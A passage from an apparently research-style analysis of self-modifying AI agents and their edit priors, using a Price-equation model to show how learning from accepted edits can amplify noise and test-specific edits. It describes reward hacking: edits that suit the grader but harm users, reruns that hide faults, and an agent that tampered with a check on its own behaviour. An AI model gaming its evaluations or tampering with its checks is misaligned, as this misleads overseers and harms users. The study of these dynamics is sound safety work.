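where the baseline is the parent's score or the initial program's score, whichever is higher. A gain of 1 earns 1.7 and a gain of 2 earns 6.4, before the system rescales the rewards to suit the problem. A draft that ruins the program earns zero, the same as one that changes nothing. Lange and colleagues chose this formula to favour models that take risks over models that make safe, minor improvements. Like rewarding an operator's largest improvement, this suits exact scores, as in circle packing, better than noisy ones.

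The tally affects which model writes the next edit, but that model never sees the tally. If one model tends to add tools and another tends to rewrite instructions, the mix of edit types could shift as a side effect, though Lange and colleagues did not measure this. The benefit is also uncertain, since their paper calls the improvement over choosing models at random slight in one place and significant in another. *MadEvolve* (2026), which applies the same rule to algorithms for cosmology, gives some independent support. It reports that the rule worked better than giving each model a fixed share of the work, because lightweight models were often good enough early in a run and stronger ones helped more with later refinements.

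### A written record in the proposer's prompt

ShinkaEvolve also keeps notes. Every few generations, a model summarises the recent programs and their results, and turns the strategies that seemed to work into recommendations. The system adds these to the prompt for later edits. SkillOpt's meta skill and the record that Yu and colleagues tested serve the same purpose for agents that edit themselves.

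Unlike an archive or a tally of models, a record of this kind directly affects the content of the next edit. It has no update formula, so how much weight each note gets depends on the model that reads it, and a lesson from one lucky success can look as reliable as a lesson from ten. Final scores fell in experiments that removed the record, which shows that it changes what the proposer does. The experiments did not measure the mix of edit types, so they are indirect evidence of an edit prior.

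Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the system added something similar to itself, a history of earlier attempts and why they failed. The full paper describes this as a way of solving tasks, so the history probably covers repeated attempts at one task and not the self-modifications of earlier generations.

### An editing procedure that the agent can rewrite

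The Darwin Gödel Machine asks o1 for an improvement using a prompt that its developers wrote and the agent can't change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The first meta agent gets almost no guidance beyond a prompt to modify any part of the codebase, though it can look at earlier agents and their results. In the main experiments, it can't change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying language model or the rule for picking parents.

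Zhang and colleagues ran this system for 100 iterations on two problems at once: predicting whether conferences accepted machine learning papers, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The initial meta agent had no memory, but the system built its own record-keeping. One edit added a tracker that compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before, and another added a file of notes.

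In one run, such notes shaped the next edit. The agent had recorded that generation 55 judged papers with 63 percent accuracy but was too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced at 61 percent. When generation 66 accepted 94 percent of papers and its accuracy fell to 52 percent, the agent blamed an overcorrection in the previous edit. It then wrote explicit criteria for rejection and set a target of 62 to 64 percent accuracy. The agent chose what to record about its edits and wrote the procedure that uses the record.

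To test whether the editing procedure had improved, Zhang and colleagues moved meta agents from finished runs to the new problem of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics questions. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to improve a basic task agent. The transferred meta agents produced a median accuracy gain of 62 percentage points, compared with zero for the original meta agent. Moving only the evolved task agent gave a median gain of 10 points. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with hand-customised prompts gained nothing in a comparable transfer.

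So the system had learned something general about making edits. It is harder to say how much it had learned, because the basic task agent scored zero simply for not giving its answers in the required format. A meta agent that knows to fix the format first gets a large part of the gain from that one edit. When the system could keep changing its meta agent for 200 iterations, it reached 61 percent from scratch and 64 percent with the transferred agents, which is not a significant difference. The transferred agents seem to have helped it improve sooner more than they raised the score it could eventually reach. The experiment also can't separate a preference for certain edit types from other useful habits, such as keeping records.

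### Model weights trained on successful edits

The systems above don't change the language model that drafts edits. SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), trains that model. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. It does this for five lists on each of 50 passages, keeps the list for each passage that led to the best answers, and trains the original model to write more lists like those 50.

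After two rounds, copies that learned from the model's lists answered 47.0 percent of questions about new passages correctly, compared with 39.7 percent for copies that learned from the untrained model's lists. Lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 percent. The fine-tuning method and the questions were the same in each case, so the improvement came from the model that wrote the lists, which is clear evidence that it had learned a prior over edits.

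In the general form of the method, the reward r is 1 if a self-edit improves the copy and 0 if it does not. Training moves the weights in the direction

Σ r · ∇ log p(edit | passage)

where p is the probability that the model writes that edit, and the gradient ∇ points towards weights that make it more likely. Each successful edit raises the probability of its own wording. Failed edits have r = 0, so they drop out of the sum.

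Repeated rounds can amplify a preference. Suppose a proposer drafts retry steps and planning rewrites equally often, and the gate accepts 60 percent of the retry steps and 10 percent of the rewrites. Retry steps then make up 86 percent of the accepted edits. If training reproduces that mix exactly, they make up 86 percent of the next round's drafts and 97 percent of its accepted edits. Probability matching, without a minimum probability, would keep them at 86 percent of drafts. Even with acceptance rates of 12 and 10 percent, the favoured type would reach 86 percent of accepted edits after ten rounds. Real training is less exact, but the basic procedure does not guarantee that the other types keep getting tried.

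SEAL learned, in part, to write more. Its lists grew longer during training, and when Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model for a long list, accuracy was 49.3 percent, higher than the trained model's accuracy with the original prompt. Training with the long-list prompt added only 2.5 points over two rounds. Training with three other prompts added between 6 and 11 points, so length does not explain all of the gain.

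A second experiment is closer to operator selection. The model chose from a menu of data transformations and training settings, then used its choice to adapt to a visual puzzle. Training raised the share of successful choices from 20 to 72.5 percent. But the test had only eight puzzles, all selected because the model could solve them with suitable settings. One human-designed configuration solved all eight, and the model could have done well by learning to make the same choice for every puzzle.

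In SEAL's passage experiments, researchers wrote the instruction, such as "produce a list of implications". In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write the instruction too. Each instruction is in effect an edit type, so their experiment shows directly how the mix of types changes. One version stored what it learned only in the weights. The other also kept a file of past instructions with their scores, and showed the model the two best and two worst.

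Both versions' proposals quickly became less varied, although the researchers drew 40 percent of them with more random settings to encourage variety. Over five rounds, the average text similarity between the five instructions in a round rose from 0.79 to 0.92 with weights alone, and from 0.81 to 0.98 with the file. The weights-only version settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, and its accuracy on new passages stayed below 29 percent. The version with the file settled on paraphrases followed by implications, and its accuracy peaked at 45.1 percent and then fell to 36.5. A simple human-written instruction to rewrite the passage in several ways scored 50.3 percent before any training, so the model had learned strong preferences for edit types that were not the best available.

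The file's two best entries were human-written instructions that the researchers included at the start, and no later proposal displaced them, so human help explains some of that version's higher accuracy. The file also had the advantage of keeping failures. In the first round, two proposals set the learning rate far too high and badly damaged the edited copies. They entered the file as the worst examples, and accuracy on new passages recovered from 4.4 to 39.5 percent in the next round. Training on successes alone would have discarded those two proposals without recording why they failed.

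Cheong and colleagues suggest that a file like theirs needs explicit pressure for novelty. ShinkaEvolve applies some by using a second model to check new programs that are too similar to existing ones. The model judges whether the difference is meaningful before the system evaluates the program.

### What an auditor can see and undo

The table runs from the least to the most direct influence on later edits.

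| Where the results are | What an accepted edit changes | What an auditor can see | How to reset it | Has it learned an edit prior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of agents (Darwin Gödel Machine) | The starting point | Every version, its parent and its score | Return to an earlier agent | Not shown |
| Tally of models (ShinkaEvolve) | Which model drafts the edit | A few numbers | Set the numbers back to their starting values | Only a preference among models |
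| Written record (SkillOpt; Yu and colleagues) | What the proposer reads | The full text, but not the weight the model gives each line | Delete the file or single entries | Probably, since removing it lowers scores |
| Editable procedure (Hyperagents) | How the agent decides on edits | All the code and notes, spread over many files | Restore the original meta agent | It edits better, but the role of edit types is unclear |
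| Model weights (SEAL; Cheong and colleagues) | The proposer itself | Only its behaviour, unless developers keep the training examples | Restore the earlier weights | Yes |

Ren and colleagues' survey makes a similar distinction, describing changes to the code around a model as faster and easier to reverse, and changes to its weights as slower but more stable. Stability is useful if the lesson is right, but a developer can't remove a single wrong lesson from the weights the way they could delete a line from a written record. The usual remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain without the offending examples, which also loses the good lessons unless someone has kept the rest of the data.

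An auditor can still discover some of what an agent has stored in its weights. SEAL trained on only 50 accepted edits in each round, few enough for a person to read. An auditor can also ask the model for proposals before and after training and compare them, as Cheong and colleagues did with their similarity scores. That would show whether the model had suddenly started proposing more retry steps, but not why.

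Code and notes are readable, but there may be a lot of them. A hyperagent can copy a lesson from its notes into a prompt or a rule in its code, where it would still apply after the notes were deleted. Records of each change help people find such lessons. Sakana AI credits the Darwin Gödel Machine's traceable lineage with exposing a case in which an agent tampered with a check on its own behaviour.

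Resetting any of these stores affects only future proposals. If a biased record has already led to ten useless retry steps, those steps remain in the agent's code after someone deletes the record. To remove them, someone has to restore a version from before the bias began or retest the accepted edits one at a time.

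## How learning from acceptance can lower real improvement

When a system retrains its proposer on accepted edits, the types of edit that are accepted most often make up a larger share of the next round's proposals. This speeds up real improvement only if those types also actually improve the system more per proposal than the types they displace.

### The covariance condition

Suppose the proposer draws each edit from a list of types. Each type has a share of proposals p, an acceptance rate a, and a mean true gain w per accepted edit, in points on an ideal test that nobody can actually run. Rejected edits change nothing, so an average proposal of that type brings a gain of

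g = a·w

A type that passes half the time and is worth 2 points when it passes has g = 1.

After each round, learning multiplies every type's share by its acceptance rate, then divides by the mean acceptance rate ā so that the shares still add up to 1:

p′ = p·a / ā, where ā = Σ p·a

The new share p′ is the type's share of the accepted edits, so this is what happens when training reproduces the mix of accepted edits exactly. The expected gain per proposal was ḡ = Σ p·g before the update. Afterwards it is

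ḡ′ = Σ p′·g = (Σ p·a·g) / ā

Subtracting the old value gives

ḡ′ − ḡ = (Σ p·a·g − ā·ḡ) / ā = Cov(a, g) / ā

The bracket is the mean of a product minus the product of the means, so it is the covariance between a type's acceptance rate and its gain per proposal, with each type weighted by its share. It is positive if the types that pass more often also tend to bring more gain per proposal. If it is negative, learning from acceptance lowers the expected gain.

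Replacing g with a in the same algebra shows that the acceptance rate changes by Var(a)/ā. A variance is never negative, so whether the agent is getting better or worse, the acceptance rate keeps rising until all the types still in use are accepted equally often.

The formula is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In his setting, a would be the fitness of a group of organisms and g would be a trait such as height. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) states the full theorem, which in the symbols used here is

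Δḡ = Cov(a, g)/ā + E(a·Δg)/ā

The second term covers changes within types, where Δg is the change in a type's gain per proposal from one round to the next. It is zero in the simple model because each type's a and w stay fixed. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) stresses that this split is accounting, not a law of change. A developer can use the split to work out how much of a decline came from the changing mix of edits, but not why the gate favours certain types.

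### An example in which learning does harm

In this constructed example, with numbers chosen to make the effect easy to see, a coding agent proposes three types of edit. Useful edits are hard to get right, so few pass. Neutral edits, such as rewording an instruction, pass fairly often because scores are noisy. Test-specific edits suit the benchmark's grader but make the agent somewhat worse for users.

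| Edit type | Starting share p | Acceptance rate a | True gain if accepted w | Gain per proposal g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.60 | 0.10 | +2 | +0.20 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Test-specific | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.30 |

At the start, the mean acceptance rate is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21 and the mean gain is 0.12 − 0.03 = +0.09. The covariance is −0.0249. Dividing it by 0.21 gives a change of −0.119, so the next round's gain should be about −0.03. The shares confirm this:

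| | Useful | Neutral | Test-specific | Acceptance rate | Gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 21% | +0.09 |
| After one update | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 33% | −0.03 |
| After two updates | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 44% | −0.14 |

The gate applies the same standards in all three rounds, and only the mix of proposals changes. With 100 proposals per round, the agent gains 9 points in the first round, loses 3 in the second and loses 14 in the third, ending about 8 points worse than it started. An agent with the same gate and no learning would have gained 27 points. The learning agent's developers would still see the acceptance rate double, and the benchmark score would rise faster because the gate accepts only edits that raise it.

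A negative covariance means that the next round will bring less improvement than this one. The agent can still be getting better, and in the example the gain turns into a loss only after the first update.

### Changing the numbers

Closing the gap in the tests would not prevent this decline. If better tests cut the acceptance rate of test-specific edits from 60 to 5 percent, the gain per proposal starts higher, at +0.118, but the first update still lowers it to +0.077. Neutral edits pass three times as often as useful ones, so the agent increasingly proposes neutral edits instead, and the gain approaches zero.

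Learning helps once the gate also rejects most neutral edits. If they too pass only 5 percent of the time, the gain rises from +0.12 to +0.15 and then +0.17 over two updates, and approaches +0.20 as useful edits come to dominate. The acceptance rate also rises, but only from 8.0 to 9.3 percent, so on a dashboard this gate looks much less productive than the original.

The covariance can be negative even if the gate never makes a mistake. In the earlier example of two operators, "polish" always passes and gains 1 point per try. "Overhaul" passes only 2 percent of the time but averages 2 points per try. If they start with equal shares, one update gives polish 98 percent of the proposals and lowers the mean gain from 1.5 to about 1.0. Every accepted edit is a real improvement, but the agent improves more slowly because it has learned to prefer small, reliable edits.

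Learning can also help when the edits most likely to be accepted are individually the least valuable. Suppose minor fixes pass half the time and are worth 1 point, while ambitious changes pass a tenth of the time and are worth 3. Minor fixes then gain 0.5 points per proposal and ambitious changes 0.3, so shifting towards minor fixes raises the average gain. An auditor who compared acceptance rates with the value of accepted edits would wrongly conclude that the shift does harm, so the audit has to compare gain per proposal instead.

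A third change to the original table shows how misleading a short trial can be. In this version, the gate accepts half of all useful edits instead of a tenth, and the neutral and test-specific edits are unchanged. The gain per proposal starts at +0.57 and rises to +0.65 by the third update, because useful edits are replacing neutral ones. But test-specific edits still pass slightly more often than useful ones, 60 percent against 50, so the ratio of test-specific to useful edits grows by a fifth at every update. The gain falls below its starting value at the sixth update and becomes negative at the seventeenth.

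The covariance changed sign because it depends on the current shares as well as the rates. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) makes the general point that the Price equation can't be iterated from mean values alone, since later generations depend on the full distribution of traits. A developer can therefore use one round's covariance to predict only the next round. A longer forecast requires every type's share and rates, including types that are still rare. If the rates stay fixed, the type with the highest acceptance rate eventually wins, whatever its true gain.

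In some experiments, removing an agent's record of past edits lowered its scores. This is evidence that learning raised the gain on fresh tasks during those runs, but it can't rule out that a type of edit that was still rare when they ended might have become dominant in longer runs.

### If the types or their rates change

The model treats all edits of one type as alike, but real types are mixtures, and a learner may pick up differences within them. The Price equation can account for these differences. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a study of how groups adopt rules for using resources, splits the equation's selection term into a covariance between groups and an average covariance within them. If the groups are edit types, these two covariances can have opposite signs.

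Suppose half of an agent's proposals are retry steps and half are planning rewrites. Planning rewrites pass 10 percent of the time and add 0.5 points when they pass. Retry steps come in two equally common kinds. One repeats a command after a network error, passes 30 percent of the time and adds 2 points when it passes. The other reruns a failing program until it happens to succeed, which hides faults from users. It passes 70 percent of the time and takes away half a point when it passes.

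As a group, retry steps pass more often than planning rewrites and bring more gain, so a learner that keeps one tally for all retry steps raises its gain per proposal from 0.09 to 0.11. A learner that tracks the two kinds of retry step separately learns that reruns pass most often, and its gain falls to −0.05. The more detailed learner does worse because it has identified more precisely which changes the gate wrongly accepts. A language model can learn such distinctions even if its developers' logs use one label for all retry steps.

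The other simplification is that a and w stay constant. They usually change, because each edit leaves fewer opportunities for similar ones. If the first update also cut the value of useful edits from 2 points to 1, the second term of the Price equation would lower the gain from −0.03 to −0.06.

Demographers have long separated these two effects. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes a method by Kitagawa that divides the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their age structure and a part due to the death rates at each age. A country's overall death rate can rise while people of every age become healthier, because the population is ageing. Similarly, an agent can get better at writing every type of edit while its average edit gets worse, because its mix of edits shifts toward worse types. If its skill improves fast enough, its average edit can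 get better despite such a shift.

The damage is sometimes limited because test-specific edits run out. Once an instruction page includes advice to write static values in spreadsheets, repeating the advice can't raise the score, so the gate will reject the repetition. Test-specific edits would then lose their high acceptance rate after a few successes, and the takeover in the constructed example would stall. This gives less protection when the tests have many separate gaps. A benchmark with one gap offers the learner little to specialise in, but a model acting as judge may have a great many small biases.

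### How other learning rules change the end point

Multiplying shares by acceptance rates eventually gives everything to one type. Probability matching, which sets each share in proportion to the operator's estimated reward, doesn't. If the estimates settle at the true acceptance rates, the constructed example has these end points:

| Rule | Useful | Neutral | Test-specific | Acceptance rate | Gain per proposal |
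|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 21% | +0.09 |
| Matching, minimum share 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 42% | −0.12 |
| Matching, no minimum | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% | −0.16 |
| Adaptive pursuit, minimum share 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 52% | −0.22 |
| Repeated multiplication | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | −0.30 |

Matching stops about halfway to the worst outcome. Without a minimum, it ends at the same shares that one multiplicative update would produce from equal shares, so the same covariance, calculated at equal shares, shows whether matching does better or worse than choosing types at random. Here it does worse, since random choice gives −0.03. No rule in the table fixes the problem, because all of them learn from acceptance. If the update used some other credit c, the gain would change by Cov(c, g)/c̄, so crediting audited gain instead can reverse the result.

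Matching is the best policy in one setting. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of identical agents that all face the same uncertain reward. In each generation, the environment rewards either finishing a task or following a rule of conduct, and only the copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose it rewards the task 80 percent of the time. An agent that always chooses the task has the best individual odds, but a population of such agents dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its copies choose the task and 20 percent choose conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time.

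A self-modifying agent would face something similar if its developers kept switching benchmarks and each benchmark accepted only one type of edit. This argument for matching does not apply when acceptance rates are fixed, as in the constructed example. The result is also about growth under whatever the environment rewards, and Brennan and colleagues note that a badly designed environment can teach undesirable behaviour just as effectively as a good one teaches desirable behaviour.

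The choice of rule also affects recovery. Suppose the developers repair the gate so that neutral and test-specific edits pass only 5 percent of the time. The multiplicative rule then needs four good updates to bring useful edits back to 60 percent of proposals if it has made two harmful updates, and 24 if it has made ten. But after ten harmful updates, useful edits would make up about one proposal in ten million, so in practice the agent would never propose one for the gate to accept.

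Brennan and colleagues find a similar relationship for good habits. In their model, an agent that learns cumulatively from people's judgements takes proportionally longer to lose what it learned the more of that experience it had, while an agent with limited memory loses it sooner. An agent that uses a running average weighted mostly towards recent verdicts recovers from a faulty gate in roughly the same time however long the fault lasted, but it would also lose good lessons quickly if a sound gate became faulty.

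### When early advantages grow

Under the multiplicative rule, two types with equal acceptance rates keep the same ratio forever. Reinforcement learning on a model's weights can behave differently. The AI alignment group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model in which each action has a score, and the probability of the action is proportional to e raised to that score (a softmax). Each training step changes an action's score in proportion to

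p × (r − r̄)

where r is the action's reward and r̄ is the average reward. The second factor is the action's advantage. The first is its current probability, since training can reinforce only what the model tries. If two actions earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more common gets the larger push at every step, so its lead keeps growing. Geodesic proves that the ratio between the two strictly increases as long as some worse action remains.

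Chance can create the initial lead. Real training estimates each step from a limited number of samples, so Geodesic also simulated runs in which the two best actions started equally likely. The runs ended with very different mixes of actions, depending on which action the model happened to sample early. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the differences between runs.

Geodesic's second case is closer to the problem of test-specific edits. A model can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or it can use a hack that always earns the full reward of 1. If 90 percent of its attempts currently use an approach that earns nothing, 9 percent use the honest approach and 1 percent use the hack, the average reward is 0.082. Training reinforces each approach in proportion to its share of attempts times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average. This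 comes to 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.082) = 0.065 for the honest approach and 0.01 × (1 − 0.082) = 0.009 for the hack, so the honest approach grows much faster at first, despite its lower reward.

That head start doesn't last. When honest attempts have replaced most of the worthless ones, the only way left to raise the reward is to hack more, and in the idealised version of the model the highest-reward action always dominates eventually. A good starting point delays this, which may suffice if training stops early enough. But some simulated runs with a favourable start still sampled the hack early by chance and learned it. Geodesic says that these models don't prove what happens in language models, and that the exact dynamics depend on the softmax.

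The covariance condition needs a small adjustment for this kind of learning. For small steps, the gain per proposal changes in proportion to

Σ p² · (a − ā)(g − ḡ)

so each type counts by the square of its share. In the constructed example, test-specific edits account for 61 percent of the initial decline under the multiplicative rule, but only 23 percent under the softmax rule. A rare type that passes often therefore does less early damage, and is harder to notice.

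Geodesic's model has only one task. *Physics of RL*, another toy model, examines more varied training. It compares reasoning aimed at reward in general with behaviour that earns high reward without any thought about reward, and finds that enough variety in training could make the reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however rare it was at the start. A plausible reason is that a general strategy is rewarded on every kind of task, whereas a specialised one is rewarded only on its own. Among edits, "match the output to what the checker reads" is general in this sense, unlike "add a retry step for network errors". If so, adding more benchmarks to a self-modification loop would reduce the reward for exploiting any one of them but could favour edits that exploit what they all share.

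### Trait Selection Decomposition

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues take up the same kind of question for AI training, asking which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures, so researchers can measure and compare explanations that they have mostly argued about in words. The team verified it empirically across different training pipelines and models.

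A trait in their setting corresponds to an edit type, and its rate corresponds to the share p. But explaining why a trait spreads doesn't show whether its spread is good. To judge that with the covariance condition, someone has to measure each type's true gain separately, because neither rewards nor gate verdicts contain it.

### From training weights to choosing edits

With only two edit types, the covariance is negative exactly when the type accepted more often brings less gain per proposal. Any rule that shifts proposals towards the more accepted type then lowers the overall gain, whether the rule is a formula, a training run or a language model reading its notes. With three or more types, the result also depends on how much each type's share of proposals changes. A model that reads a written record follows no known formula, so the equation can indicate the direction of the effect but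 not its size.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning campaign that generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks, whereas a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine has 80 edits. With so few edits, luck can matter more than the average tendencies in the model. In the constructed example, if each round has ten proposals, the first round's accepted edits have a 44 percent chance of including no useful ones. A proposer trained to copy that mix exactly would never propose a useful edit again. With 100 proposals, the chance is 0.2 percent. Small loops therefore benefit more from reserving a minimum share of proposals for each type of edit, or from waiting for several rounds of verdicts before learning from them.

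During weight training, a bad attempt affects the model only through the update that follows it. A self-modifying agent keeps the accepted edit itself, which can change the rates for all the other edits. For example, a test-specific edit that rewrites the instructions for drafting edits may alter a and w for every type at once.

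## Edits accepted by chance

In the constructed example, neutral edits such as a reworded instruction passed the gate 30 percent of the time. That rate is realistic because the usual gate keeps any edit that raises the score, and scores on a small test set vary so much that about a third of neutral edits pass.

### The odds for a useless edit

Suppose a reworded instruction slightly changes the behaviour of the coding agent with 40 tasks but not its ability. The old and new versions get the same result on 32 tasks and different results on 8. Each version is equally likely to pass each of those 8 tasks, and the score rises if the new version passes at least 5 of them. Of the 256 equally likely outcomes, the new version passes exactly 5 in 56, 6 in 28, 7 in 8 and all 8 in 1. The gate therefore accepts the edit with probability 93/256, or about 36 percent.

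Mildly harmful edits also get through. If the new version wins each of the 8 tasks with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, it still passes 17 percent of the time.

A larger test set screens out more harmful edits but not more useless ones. With 400 tasks and differing results on 80 of them, the harmful edit's chance of acceptance falls to about 3 percent, but the useless edit's chance rises to 46 percent because ties are rarer. A larger set does reduce the false gain from an edit accepted by chance, from an average of 7.5 points with 40 tasks to about 2 points with 400.

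### How PACE measured it

ZayxShawn's PACE experiments used three small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their weights stayed fixed, and a separate model proposed one edit to the system prompt per round. The gate used the same 40 maths problems in every round, and the accepted edits were audited on 120 fresh ones.

In the first setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so each run offered one large real gain among many noisy proposals. This setting had five runs per model and excluded the smallest model, which could not do the problems even without the planted instruction. The second setting included all the models, with three runs each. It had no planted instruction, and the models answered with some randomness, as deployed agents usually do.

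| Setting | Model | Usual gate: edits accepted per run | Share that were false | Accuracy change (points) | PACE gate: edits accepted per run | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Planted instruction | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| Random answers | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Random answers | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
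| Random answers | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

With the planted instruction, 33 percent of the edits that the usual gate accepted for the 1.5B model made the model worse, compared with 10 percent for the 3B model. The other false acceptances made no difference on the audit.

The useless edits did surprisingly little damage. The 3B model accepted about 13 of them per run and performed as well at the end as at the start. The 1.5B model's decline is well within the variation between runs, so only the smallest model shows a fairly clear decline. With 120 problems, the audit can easily miss a tiny gain, so some of the "false" acceptances were probably small improvements.

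### Testing an edit by betting

PACE's gate compares the two versions problem by problem:

1. Run both versions on the same problem. If both succeed or both fail, ignore it.
2. Start with an imaginary stake of 1. At each problem where the versions differ, bet half the current stake on the new version. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
3. Accept the edit as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a useless edit. At α = 0.05 the target is 20. If the problems run out first, reject the edit.

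The general update is

E ← E · (1 + λ(2w − 1))

where E is the stake, λ is the fraction bet (here 0.5), and w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

An edit needs at least eight wins to pass, or ten if it loses once, because seven straight wins bring the stake only to 17.1, while eight bring it to 25.6. An edit with five wins and three losses, which the usual gate accepts, ends with a stake of 0.95. If the versions differ on only eight tasks, a useless edit's chance of passing falls from 93/256 under the usual gate to 1/256.

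The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a result about fair games. If the two versions are equally good, a bet is as likely to multiply the stake by 1.5 as by 0.5, so on average the stake stays at 1. If the stake reached 20 more than 5 percent of the time, a gambler who always stopped there would average more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5 percent limit holds however many problems the loop uses, so the gate can check the stake after every problem and stop early. In the 1.5B runs with the planted instruction, PACE needed 1,712 problem evaluations, compared with 2,080 for the usual gate.

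The gate also rejects real improvements. An edit that wins 60 percent of the differing problems is clearly useful, but six wins and four losses multiply the stake by 0.71, so more testing usually shrinks the stake. An edit must win about 63 percent to break even. Betting a smaller fraction would lower that threshold, but the stake would need more problems to reach 20. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, the gain was 18 points with the usual gate and 14 with PACE.

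The 5 percent limit applies to each edit separately, so a run with 100 useless proposals could accept five on average. It also assumes that, for a useless edit, the problems where results differ behave like fair coin tosses, which may be false if the proposer has already adapted to those 40 problems. ZayxShawn tested only prompt edits, with one family of small models and one proposer. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did just as well with the planted instruction.

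### Larger studies of the gate

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran a larger study and registered their hypotheses in advance. Models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving maths problems. In each round a model wrote four versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. With 16 reused test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

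The effect is clearest when little real improvement is left to find. Hu and Tang also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, the gains measured in its loops were 12.5 points on questions and 14.1 on bank messages, but accuracy on unseen items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points, respectively.

So false gains are easy to reproduce, but the damage reported in PACE is not. In the registered runs on bank messages, loops with 16 items ended only 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, which is indistinguishable from no change. Stricter gates did not improve whole runs either. On question classification, runs that used a conventional significance test ended 7.4 points below runs with the usual gate for one model and 12.3 points below for another, because the test rejected real improvements. PACE's gate would also have rejected real improvements,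 since it requires eight more wins than losses, which 16 items rarely produce.

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with their SAGE gate. This paired statistical gate gave a higher final score than SkillOpt's gate in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. But 6.2 of those points came from comparing the versions task by task and penalising edits that break solved tasks, and 2.5 came from adding the significance test. On some of these benchmarks, the usual gate had accepted edits that broke many solved tasks, so a strict gate had much more harm to prevent.

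A reused test set may also limit the damage through what Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose a lucky edit lifts the coding agent's score from 24 to 27 without improving it. The next useless edit has to beat 27, and it is unlikely to be lucky on the same tasks. Small real improvements face the same barrier. The data fit this explanation, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. If the loop instead reruns the current agent in every round and its answers vary randomly between runs, earlier luck mostly disappears from its score, and so does the barrier. This may be why the models in PACE whose answers varied this way accepted so many edits.

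### When a proposer learns from luck

Neither PACE nor Hu and Tang's study shows what happens when the proposer learns from the verdicts. PACE's proposer was given only the current prompt, and Hu and Tang's was given the current instruction and four failed examples. Their results measure the first step, in which a useless edit is accepted by chance. The later steps are an inference. In those steps, the proposer credits that type of edit and proposes it more often, which creates more chances for such edits to be accepted by luck.

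Suppose an agent tries ten useless edit types five times each, and each try has a 36 percent chance of passing. There is about a 47 percent chance that at least one type passes four or five times, and about a 67 percent chance that at least one never passes. The agent's record could easily show an 80 percent success rate for one type and zero for another, even though both are equally useless.

Whether this mistake lasts depends on how the agent learns. If it keeps an average acceptance rate for each type, its estimate for the lucky type moves back towards 36 percent with further tries. If the system trains the proposer on accepted edits, the lucky type keeps its larger share until chance changes it again. A written record that lists only accepted edits can also mislead, because a type that the agent proposes often will collect more successes even if its acceptance rate is ordinary.

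More evidence doesn't help if some types of edit reliably pass by chance more often than others. Suppose a small fix and a sweeping rewrite both make the agent worse by two tasks in 40 on average. The fix changes the results of 4 tasks, each for the better with probability 0.25 and otherwise for the worse. The rewrite changes 20, each for the better with probability 0.45. The fix raises the score 5 percent of the time, and the rewrite does so 25 percent of the time. An agent that counted acceptances would correctly learn that rewrites pass five times as often. If rewrites began as half of all proposals, one round of training on accepted edits would raise their share to 83 percent, and the expected loss per proposal would grow. Both types do the same harm once accepted, but rewrites pass more often, so the covariance between acceptance rate and gain per proposal is negative. Noise alone can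 cause this, even when the tests measure the right thing.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) provides the nearest experimental evidence. It retested two methods that let agents build up a written memory as they work through tasks, and found that the self-improvement loop could amplify noise already in the evaluation. When the tasks were shuffled, performance fell by 4.5 percent instead of rising by the expected 1.5 percent. This supports the inference only indirectly, because the memories hold lessons about tasks, not edits.

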